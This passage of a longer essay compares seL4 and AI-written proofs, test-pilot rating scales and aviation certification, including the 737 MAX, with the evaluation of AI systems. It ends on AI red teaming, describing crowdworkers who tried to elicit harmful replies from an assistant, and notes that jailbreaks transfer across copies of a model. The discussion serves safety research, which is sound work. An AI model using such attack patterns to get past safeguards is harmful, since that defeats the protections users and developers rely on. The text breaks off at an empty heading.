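Researchers did later write a mathematical proof for the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 to one. Hardly anybody else had the people and time to do the same.

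Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this, because a language model's mistakes do unusually little harm when it writes proofs. A small, trusted program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any that are invalid, and the model then tries again.

The change began within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with a company called Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned the claim behind each test into a theorem that no input below 64 megabytes makes the program crash, misuse memory or violate one of its own internal checks. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes'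 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). According to a Russian-language report by OpenNET (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs apply to compiled programs, the form that the computer runs, so a faulty compiler cannot introduce a mistake after the proof. They assume a simplified RISC-V computer running one task at a time. A week later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof for a complete program on x86, a more widely used processor type that is harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believed it was the first published proof of its kind.

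### Proof of what?

A proof shows that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. "Does not crash" is a convenient specification because it means the same thing for every program, but a library that decodes pictures could meet it and still turn every picture upside down. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and OpenNET lists simultaneous tasks and hardware faults among the risks the proofs do not cover.

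*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: the property, the model of the system, the assumptions, and the match between these and the system people actually use. The proof checker cannot confirm that match. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it followed a formal account of how Python behaves. Even with this proof, the project used ordinary testing to check whether the interpreter behaved like the standard one. It ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The exceptions were known oddities.

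Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe from their work at a verification company that the hard part is now deciding what to prove, since AI can write the proofs. AI is less dependable at that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. The checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, which could give false assurance much as the 4758's certificate did.

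For a language model, the difficulty starts before translation, with defining the property to be proved. Suppose a bank wants its chatbot never to mislead a customer about a loan. Whether an answer misleads depends on what the customer already knows, what the chatbot left out and what a reasonable person would take it to mean. Nobody has an exact definition of "misleading" to give a proof checker. Rules about single actions are easier to write, but following them may not produce the desired outcome. The same survey describes a study of AI agents carrying out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

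Formal verification is better suited to the software around the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends it for the infrastructure used to train and run AI systems, partly because AI agents might try to exploit flaws there. The bank could likewise specify, and perhaps prove, that its database never releases a balance without a valid login from the account's owner. The database would then withhold a stranger's balance from a thief, whatever the thief told the chatbot. The bank would still need people to test whether they can get the chatbot to mislead someone about a loan.

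## How did test flying turn pilots' opinions into requirements?

"Pleasant to fly" is about as hard to define as "misleading", but aeronautical engineers turned much of it into numbers. The early handling requirements were vague. The US government's specification for the Wright brothers' aeroplane required that it be simple enough for intelligent men to master in a reasonable time. Harper and Cooper (1984), in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, note that this vagueness set the maker and the buyer up for a dispute, as it would many times in later years.

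Test pilots of the First World War probably did little more than land safely and describe what they noticed, and no instruments recorded what the aircraft did. A pilot who flew a modern replica of the Sopwith Camel, a British fighter of that war, found the elevator and rudder extremely light, but the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, took enormous force to move. A designer who heard only that such an aircraft was "bad to fly" would not know which control to change, or by how much.

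### Comparing instruments with opinions

In *What engineers know and how they know it*, Vincenti (1990), an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, traces how American engineers worked out what to require of an aircraft's handling between 1918 and 1943. They could not have determined from theory alone how hard a pilot would want to pull on a stick. Vincenti identifies at least seven elements in the process, including better instruments, clearer opinions from pilots and measurements on many kinds of aircraft.

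Much of the work took place at NACA, the government's aviation research agency and the forerunner of NASA. In 1919 Edward Warner and F. H. Norton ran one of its first flight tests of stability and control. Pilots in the 1920s had a kneepad for notes, a stopwatch and a spring balance to measure the force on the controls. NACA then developed instruments that recorded an aircraft's behaviour on film, so that engineers could compare the readings with the pilot's opinion.

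Engineers could turn pilots' opinions into requirements only if pilots reported what they observed. Harper and Cooper describe one contract test pilot who hid his notes from the engineers and told them only what he thought the remedy should be. Engineers misled this way learned to value pilots who described the problem before proposing a solution.

In the mid-1930s the Douglas company was designing a large airliner, the DC-4, and asked Warner to write requirements for its handling. Warner sat on NACA's main committee and persuaded the agency to test the requirements on an existing aircraft. *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Soule, 1940) reported the results. Several requirements needed revision, and NACA needed to test other types of aircraft before it could trust the rest.

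Robert Gilruth, a NACA engineer, led the larger programme that followed. His *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* drew on complete tests of 16 aircraft made by 1941. He wanted requirements that were easy to measure but still captured something fundamental, and he gave the reasons for each one. For example, he limited the pull needed for landing to 35 pounds on a stick or 50 pounds on a wheel, which was 80% of what a pilot could manage with one hand.

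By comparing measurements with pilots' opinions, engineers also learned which measurements to ignore. After a disturbance, an aircraft may slowly rise and fall while its speed changes. Engineers knew this motion well and could measure how quickly it died away, but that rate did not correlate with how efficiently pilots could fly the aircraft, so Gilruth set no requirement for it. He did set one for a much faster oscillation, which made flying in rough air unpleasant.

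### Pounds of pull per g

One of Gilruth's most useful quantities was stick force per g. When a pilot pulls back on the stick to tighten a turn, everyone aboard feels heavier. In level flight the load is 1 g, and at 3 g people feel three times their normal weight. Stick force per g is the extra pull needed for each extra g:

stick force per g = pull on the stick ÷ (load in g − 1)

The formula assumes that the pilot has first adjusted the aircraft to fly level with no force on the stick. If a fighter pilot does this and then holds a steady 3 g turn with the gauge showing a pull of 10 pounds, the stick force per g is 10 ÷ (3 − 1), or 5 pounds. At 5 g the gauge should show 20 pounds, because Gilruth also required the pull to rise in proportion to the g added above the 1 g of level flight.

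Fighter pilots considered anything above 6 pounds per g heavy, so Gilruth made that the upper limit for lighter aircraft. He allowed up to 50 pounds per g for transports and heavy bombers, which do not have to manoeuvre continuously.

Controls can also be so light that a pilot may accidentally pull hard enough to damage the aircraft. Gilruth therefore required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the structure's maximum allowed load. For a fighter with a limit of 9 g, that is 30 ÷ (9 − 1), or about 4 pounds per g. The acceptable range for such a fighter was therefore about 4 to 6 pounds per g, and the one in the example passes. At 2 pounds per g, a pull of only 16 pounds would take such a fighter to its limit.

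Later work helped explain why pilots cared about this number. Harper and Cooper describe an exercise in which a pilot aims the same aircraft at a ground target with different stick forces. With light forces, the pilot says that the aircraft responds quickly but tends to overshoot, and with heavy forces that it is sluggish but steady. The aircraft responds to its control surfaces in the same way in both cases. The pilot's comments describe how the aircraft behaves with that pilot at the controls. An engineer who measured only the aircraft would miss this.

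Stick force per g did not capture everything, so for highly manoeuvrable aircraft Gilruth also required at least four inches of stick movement over a specified manoeuvre, so that the pilot could judge it by feel. The US Navy issued a comprehensive specification for flying qualities in 1942, and the Army Air Forces followed in 1943. These specifications gave designers numerical targets that buyers could check in flight.

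### Three questions and ten ratings

The numbers covered one characteristic at a time, but a pilot has to cope with all of them at once. After the war, engineers built aircraft whose response they could alter in flight, and asked pilots to judge the results. Pilots found that the response could be too fast, although engineers had expected faster always to be better. Laboratories needed a common scale to compare such opinions, but each tended to use its own.

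George Cooper, a NASA test pilot, published the first widely used scale for rating how an aircraft handles in 1957. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) replaced it with the version that became the international standard. Before anyone gives a rating, the engineers and pilots must agree on the task, the conditions and two levels of performance, "desired" and "adequate". For a landing, they might draw a small rectangle around the touchdown point for desired performance and a larger one for adequate.

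After flying the task, the pilot answers up to three questions in order:

1. Is the aircraft controllable?
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload?
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement?

A "no" to the first question gives a rating of 10. Otherwise the answers narrow the choice to three ratings, which differ mainly in how much extra effort and attention the pilot needs to make up for the aircraft's faults.

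| Category | Rating | What the pilot reports |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 1 | excellent, with no need to compensate |
| Satisfactory | 2 | good, with negligible faults and no need to compensate |
| Satisfactory | 3 | mildly unpleasant, but desired performance takes minimal compensation |
| Adequate, but should be improved | 4 | annoying faults, and desired performance takes moderate compensation |
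| Adequate, but should be improved | 5 | objectionable faults, and adequate performance takes considerable compensation |
| Adequate, but should be improved | 6 | very objectionable faults, and adequate performance takes extensive compensation |
| Inadequate | 7 | adequate performance is out of reach at a tolerable workload, but control is not in doubt |
| Inadequate | 8 | considerable compensation needed just to keep control |
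| Inadequate | 9 | intense compensation needed just to keep control |
| Uncontrollable | 10 | loss of control at some point in the task |

Suppose a pilot keeps control and always lands inside the larger rectangle, but often misses the smaller one. The work is hard but tolerable, and the pilot wants the aircraft improved. Those judgements narrow the rating to 4, 5 or 6, and if the pilot had to compensate considerably, the rating is 5.

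Even whether an aircraft is controllable depends on the task. A fighter that starts to swing out of control during combat manoeuvres gets a 10 for combat, even if the swinging stops when the pilot breaks off the fight.

Landing scores can't replace the pilot's opinion, because pilots adapt, and a good one may land two aircraft equally well even though one of them takes all of the pilot's attention. Measuring how much the pilot moves the controls doesn't solve the problem, because an aircraft that responds late would look better than one that responds promptly. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) explains that pilots typically make smaller movements when an aircraft responds late, to avoid making things worse.

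Cooper and Harper did not claim that the ratings were evenly spaced. The step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5, so an average of several ratings can mislead. They regarded the number as shorthand for the pilot's comments, which show an engineer what to fix. Users often kept the number and neglected the rest. The original card had definitions of its terms on the back, and Bailey and colleagues report that this side had been "lost over the years".

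### How far do trained pilots agree?

A pilot who has flown only one or two types of aircraft may not know how good or bad handling can be. Pilots also normally have to adapt to whatever aircraft they are given, so such a pilot has learned to blame himself or herself for any difficulty. NACA dealt with this early on by having its test pilots fly many different aircraft.

Military test-pilot schools later made this experience part of a course. In 1960 the US Navy's school added an in-flight simulator, an aircraft that can imitate the handling of others. The Air Force's school did the same in 1963. Pilots and engineers could feel the effect of a change in the controls and learn to describe it in the same terms.

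Harper and Cooper also recommended that, during the experiment, pilots not know the aircraft's measured characteristics or hear one another's ratings. They advised repeating some configurations under a different label to check whether a pilot was consistent. They expected a pilot's ratings of the same configuration to vary by less than one point from their central value.

Different pilots disagree more than that. In Taylor and Iliff's *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities* (1969), experienced pilots rated the same simulated aircraft. The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.0 at the good end of the scale and 2.0 in the middle. If ratings are spread in a bell curve around 5, a standard deviation of 2.0 would put nearly half of them outside the category from 4 to 6. The study used an older scale and let pilots choose their own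 manoeuvres, so it does not show how well the Cooper-Harper method works. But pilots generally gave the same aircraft worse ratings when they had a specific mission in mind, which shows why the task needs to be specified.

Pilots given the same task can still disagree. For *Handling Qualities Rating Scale*, Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto (2024) had six experienced test pilots fly emergencies in a moving simulator based on a Boeing 777. All six had the same briefing procedure and starting conditions, and all used the Cooper-Harper scale. On one task their ratings ranged from 2, which means the aircraft is good, to 9, which means the pilot is struggling to keep control.

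The researchers suspected that pilots had interpreted some of the instructions differently, which a better briefing might fix. But in one landing approach with a damaged elevator, only one pilot found the workload intolerable. That pilot's control technique did not explain the difference, which seemed to come from how the pilot perceived the work. The conditions were extreme, and in some of them the simulator was set to delay the pilots' inputs. Pilots probably agree more about ordinary aircraft, but safety decisions often concern aircraft close to the limit.

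Pilots sometimes give different ratings even when they agree about what the aircraft does. Bailey and colleagues describe aircraft that rolled so abruptly that pilots had to handle them very gently. Some pilots gave a 4 because they could achieve the desired performance with moderate effort. Others achieved it too, but gave a 7 because they thought the abruptness had to be fixed. The pilots' comments explained the disagreement, which an average of 5.5 would have hidden.

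Bailey and colleagues think that poorly defined tasks and standards cause much more of the variation in pilots' ratings than the scale itself, which some critics blame. They also report that pilots rate more consistently when they work through the scale's questions in order. Clearer definitions and answering questions in order may also reduce disagreement about whether an AI model's answer is harmful, but aviation's experience suggests that some would remain.

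### What stayed a matter of judgement

NACA and the armed forces took more than twenty years to get from the first flight tests to military specifications, and another quarter of a century to get to the Cooper-Harper scale. Engineers had many aircraft to compare and could measure the same manoeuvres on each. Aircraft changed enormously, but as Harper and Cooper point out, pilots stayed much the same, so a limit based on the strength of a pilot's arm would still make sense for the next aircraft.

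Even so, the requirements could fall behind new technology. When computers began to carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, they introduced small delays that the existing criteria did not cover. A delay of 0.15 seconds is barely noticeable in a violent manoeuvre, but can make the nose swing back and forth when the pilot tries to hold it on a point. Several new fighters and the Space Shuttle had serious problems of this kind, which neither analysis nor ground simulation had predicted.

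AI red teams could borrow test flying's procedure more easily than its numbers. They can agree on a task and a standard before testing, keep comments with every score and include hidden repeats. But an attacker can switch to a new method whenever the old one stops working, whereas landing an aircraft remains much the same task from year to year.

In aviation, people still had to decide which tasks to test, how much work was tolerable and whether to accept the result. One airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 or 6 for landing, which meant they were good enough for the job, but said his airline would not accept anything worse than 4.5. The two judgements could both be right, because an aircraft could be good enough for the job and still fall short of what the airline was willing to buy.

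People also had to look for problems that the agreed tasks did not reveal. Bailey and colleagues advise development teams to search deliberately for handling problems, including the effects of failures and of errors in the teams' own assumptions. They say this causes managers more consternation than any of their other advice, because the team appears to be trying to make the aircraft fail.

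## How did aviation learn from failures, and does its way of certifying fit AI?

For much of its history, aviation learned mainly from crashes, so people died before problems were fixed. Investigators studied the wreckage to find out what had gone wrong, and their findings led to changes in design, rules or training. From the 1960s onwards, regulators and airlines also tried to learn from near misses and to work out, before an aircraft carried passengers, how it might fail.

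They also kept investigating crashes, under the Annex 13 rules of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and leaves blame to other proceedings. The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the country where the aircraft was designed takes part. After Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, each country led the investigation of its own crash, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both.

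The NTSB told a Senate committee that it determines probable causes and recommends changes, but does not write operating standards or certify anyone. So it has no approvals of its own to defend, but it also can't force anyone to take its advice. Investigations can also be slow, and the airlines' trade association, IATA, worries that the delays are holding back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

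### Near misses and the people who report them

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding (NASA, 2021). The crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

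The people involved in a near miss often know best what went wrong, but describing it may mean admitting that they broke a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was unlikely to get honest reports from people it might punish, so it asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run a confidential scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA paid for the scheme, which opened in April 1976.

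Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all send reports to NASA. According to the FAA, someone who reports within ten days of an incident gets limited immunity from FAA penalties. NASA may not tell the FAA who was involved, and the FAA may not try to find out. NASA removes identifying details before passing on the lessons.

The promise of confidentiality met with scepticism at first, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. By 2017 the system had received more than 1.3 million reports (NASA, 2017). Because reporting is voluntary, these numbers can't show how often something goes wrong. A rise in reports about one airport might mean that it has become more dangerous, or that its pilots trust the system more.

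Airlines teach crew members to tell the captain when they notice a problem during a flight, and teach captains to listen. This training is called crew resource management. LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) gives much of the credit for aviation's safety to such training and to learning openly from errors. It argues that strict, punitive policies would probably do harm, and attributes aviation's success to "insight rather than oversight".

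### How much safer is flying, and why?

ICAO's figures for scheduled commercial flights show how safe flying has become, and how much the numbers still move from year to year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 66 | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 1.87 | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| Deaths | 72 | 296 | 387 |

Most aviation accidents kill nobody. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, but deaths rose because one Air India crash killed 260 people. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 38 million flights for 2025, so a rate of 0.11 means about four fatal accidents. IATA counted eight for the same year, so even aviation's basic statistics depend on who is counting and what they include.

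In the 1960s, British regulators assumed about one severe accident per million hours of flight. If the average flight now lasts two hours, the 2024 and 2025 rates equal one fatal accident per 7 million and 18 million hours respectively. The improvement is large, although "severe" and "fatal" don't mean quite the same thing.

Nobody can say how much of aviation's improvement in safety came from investigations, confidential reports or crew training. Airlines and regulators introduced them over the same decades as better engines, simulators, navigation and weather forecasts, and there was no similar industry without them for comparison. The case for them rests more on particular events. For example, a system for sharing near misses could have warned TWA's pilots about that approach to Dulles.

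### The one-in-a-billion requirement

To decide which failures matter most, a manufacturer of large aircraft lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each by how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that a design complies.

| Severity | What the failure could do | Most often it may happen, on average |
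|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly increase the crew's work | once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | significantly increase the crew's work, or cause distress and possibly injuries | once in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | seriously injure or kill a few people, or overload the crew | once in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | once in a billion hours |

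The last figure comes from rough assumptions that British regulators made for Concorde, rather than from engineering theory. They started from a rate of one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of these accidents. A new aircraft should do better than that, so all its catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking this total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that its systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and gave each an equal share of the total, one in a billion hours.

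The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe. The FAA says the numbers are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculation alone is not enough. A design also fails if any single fault could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that fault.

### Three divided by n

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from a model in which trials are independent and a system has the same unknown probability p of failing in each one. The chance of passing one trial without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n trials is (1 − p)^n.

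If testers see no failures, p could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. The usual way to limit this is to find the value of p at which such luck would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is 3/n, because a higher p would produce such a run less than one time in twenty.

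If the chatbot from the earlier bank example refused all 500 requests for other people's data, the bank can use this rule to put the failure rate below 3/500, or 0.6%. If customers then make 100,000 similar requests in a year, there could still be as many as 600 leaks within that bound.

If each flight hour counts as a trial, showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without that failure. One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340,000 years. All the world's airlines together, making as many flights as in 2025 at two hours each, would need about forty years. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that Boeing flew that aircraft for more than 2,000 hours before the FAA approved it. On their own, 2,000 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 1.5 per 1,000 hours.

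Engineers would not save time by fixing bugs as they find them and projecting the improvement forwards. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a flight control system. They would wait about 340,000 years, on average, for the last of those bugs to appear.

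### What fills the gap

Aircraft designers achieve much of the reliability they need through redundancy. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Joint failures are more likely when one event can disable both systems. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over Indonesia, though the crew restarted them and landed safely. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators rely heavily on redundancy even though it is hard to predict how much it will help. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for shared causes such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and for design mistakes that affect every copy of a part.

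Redundancy helps least with software. Two copies of the same program make the same mistake on the same input. Versions written by separate teams help less than one might hope, because Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that such versions would fail independently.

The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system in every situation, so it looks at how carefully people did the work. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178, currently DO-178C, and its requirements are stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. For the most critical software, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This makes mistakes less likely but doesn't measure how many remain. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software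 is "relatively modest".

Yet airliners seem to be about as reliable as the rules require. In an essay for The MIT Press Reader, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, the sociologist John Downer calculates from accident rates that airliners' critical systems go more than a billion hours between failures. If testing and calculation can't establish that reliability in advance, something else must explain it.

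Downer's *Rational Accidents* argues that airliners are reliable mostly because of experience with stable designs. Manufacturers change airliners slowly, so each new model resembles aircraft that have already flown for many millions of hours. Investigators find the rare failures that nobody predicted, engineers remove them, and most of the improvement carries over to the next model. On this view, the one-in-a-billion calculation describes reliability that came largely from this experience, and an industry that copies the calculation without the experience won't get the same result. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) similarly argues that people can know how reliable jetliners are, but not how reliable nuclear reactors are.

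I find this a persuasive explanation of why assessments of airliners have been reliable, although it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of the other methods. Engineers also used redundancy and careful analysis throughout those decades, and without them there might have been too many crashes to learn calmly from each one.

### How the 737 MAX got through

The 737 was a familiar design. Regulators first certified it in 1967, and the MAX was its fourth generation. But Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, and added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the aircraft and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose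 down again five seconds later.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major". The limits in the table above therefore allowed it to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic failure, and the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe did not apply.

Boeing's classification assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and deal with the problem, and FAA guidance supported that assumption. Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the simulation included the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controlled but not the sensor fault that might cause it. The test therefore left out most of what would confuse a pilot in a real flight, where the same fault would also shake the captain's control column as a stall warning and set off airspeed and altitude alerts.

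In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia faced all of these at once. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On that aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS used, and landed safely. That crew's captain reported several of the alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft took off again with the fault. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and 157 people died.

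The FAA had not examined MCAS closely because it had delegated much of the certification to a unit of Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had designed MCAS for a narrow set of high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Some certification documents did not reflect these changes. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and the team heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the regulator. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of it.

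The team did not reject delegation, which most aviation authorities use, and said it need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. A report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), was harsher, calling the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". "Insight rather than oversight" now looks like a false choice, because the FAA could have gained the insight Boeing's engineers had into MCAS only by asking them harder questions.

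MCAS did what its designers had specified. The FAA (2022) lists its faults as reliance on a single sensor, repeated commands, and too much power over the tail. Those were all decisions about what the program should do, so even code without bugs would have had the same faults.

### What changed after the crashes

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots respond. The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to document failures clearly, along with how long pilots take to respond to them. Ryan reports that the MAX 10, which the FAA certified in October 2026, was the first airliner to go through the law's full requirements. It has a better system for handling false sensor readings. Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, to update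 the MAX aircraft already in service.

The FAA also withdrew some of the authority it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that allow each newly built MAX to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing took turns issuing them. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the FAA compared eight months of results from its own inspectors and Boeing's, found them similar, and returned the authority to Boeing in July 2026. Comparing results is a sensible way to check a delegate, although Boeing's inspectors presumably knew about the comparison. The comparison concerned whether Boeing was building aircraft properly, so it could not have revealed a mistaken assumption in the design.

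### What AI developers might borrow

Some proposals would apply aviation's methods of analysis to AI. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people working on machine learning about two methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis, they look for interactions that can be dangerous even when every part works as intended, which largely describes the problem with the MAX. The researchers concluded that the methods could give structure to disjointed and inconsistent work, but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. The study collected first reactions, so it could not show whether the methods prevent harm.

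Chatzipanagiotis, as described in *Beyond Training* (2026), argues that the European Union should separate the reporting of AI incidents from legal liability and create independent bodies to investigate them. This proposal borrows the part of aviation's system that depends least on how aircraft work, since people who fear punishment keep quiet in any industry. *Beyond Training* also warns of problems when the same organisations play several roles, and regards aviation as only a partial model.

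*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI statistically. It cites the one-in-a-billion requirement as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems, and says that no airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Regulators can set such a limit, but aviation has never verified that number for software by testing, and the claim about crashes holds only if MCAS is not counted as a software failure.

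*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements transfer to the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, but not to the systems themselves. An assessor could check, for example, that such a document states where its rules apply and what evidence supports them. This is feasible, but it is not yet clear that better documents lead to safer systems, and the paper acknowledges that finding out would take data on actual failures. One reason for doubt is that vendors under the Orange Book produced many documents that their own engineers never used.

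Aviation has not settled how to certify neural networks in its own aircraft either. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) discusses ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and cites a review that found no single method is enough at every level of risk. Formal proof, monitoring during use and limits built into the design each cover only some of what certifiers need to know. A chatbot has to deal with anything a person can type, whereas a collision warning system works from a fairly short list of measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

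### Where the comparison breaks down

If Downer is right about stable designs, the speed of AI development is a serious problem. Boeing was still refining the 737 almost sixty years after its first certification, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. Developers may learn little about a new model from experience with the old one.

On the other hand, experience with AI builds up much faster. A popular chatbot could hold three billion conversations in weeks, enough in principle to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion conversations. But someone would have to recognise the failures. A crash is hard to miss, whereas a customer who gets plausible but wrong advice about a loan may never find out. Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's answer can take much longer than producing it.

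Every copy of a model also has the same flaws from the first day, so a jailbreak that works on one will usually work on all of them. The MAX had this problem too, since every aircraft had the same MCAS. Aviation's probabilities work best for failures that affect one aircraft at a time, such as a worn-out sensor. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can at least repair all the copies at once, which airlines can't do with their fleets.

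Aircraft engineers can use physics to predict what will happen between the conditions they have tested. If they know how hard a pilot must pull on the stick at 3 g and at 5 g, they have good reason to expect a force in between at 4 g. No comparable theory predicts how a language model will respond to a request that falls between two it has already refused. A small change of wording may be enough to make it comply.

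Attackers choose their inputs, and this is the hardest difference to get around. The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble actual use, and Butler and Finelli assume that inputs arrive at random. Nobody chooses icing conditions to exploit an aircraft's weaknesses, but a thief who finds one request in a million that the chatbot answers wrongly will send it every time and can share it with other thieves. The bank's 0.6% may be a fair estimate for ordinary customers who ask for the wrong account by mistake, but it is not an upper bound on a thief's success rate. The FAA itself applies its probabilities only to hazards that it calls "statistically controllable".

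This objection applies less to the rule against single failures, because the rule doesn't require anyone to know how often a failure will happen. If a chatbot can move money, the bank can assume that somebody will eventually get it to make a fraudulent transfer, and require a separate check before the money leaves. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check, since the thief's message might work on both.

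## How is AI red teaming done now, and how much of it is craft?

In one of the first large AI red teaming exercises, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The workers received a few example topics and otherwise chose their own approach. After each message, the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

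The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them, and some people were much better at it than others. A few reused one template with the names changed, which let them earn more because they were paid per task. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the assistant could write code. Staff who tested the models informally found a successful type of attack that was missing from the published data.

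Three reviewers then read each of 1,000 attacks and rated their success. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attackers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers. Some of this disagreement arose because the researchers had deliberately not defined "harmful". They wrote that they had worked in isolation and wanted the field to settle basic questions such as what counts as a successful attack.

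### A present-day exercise

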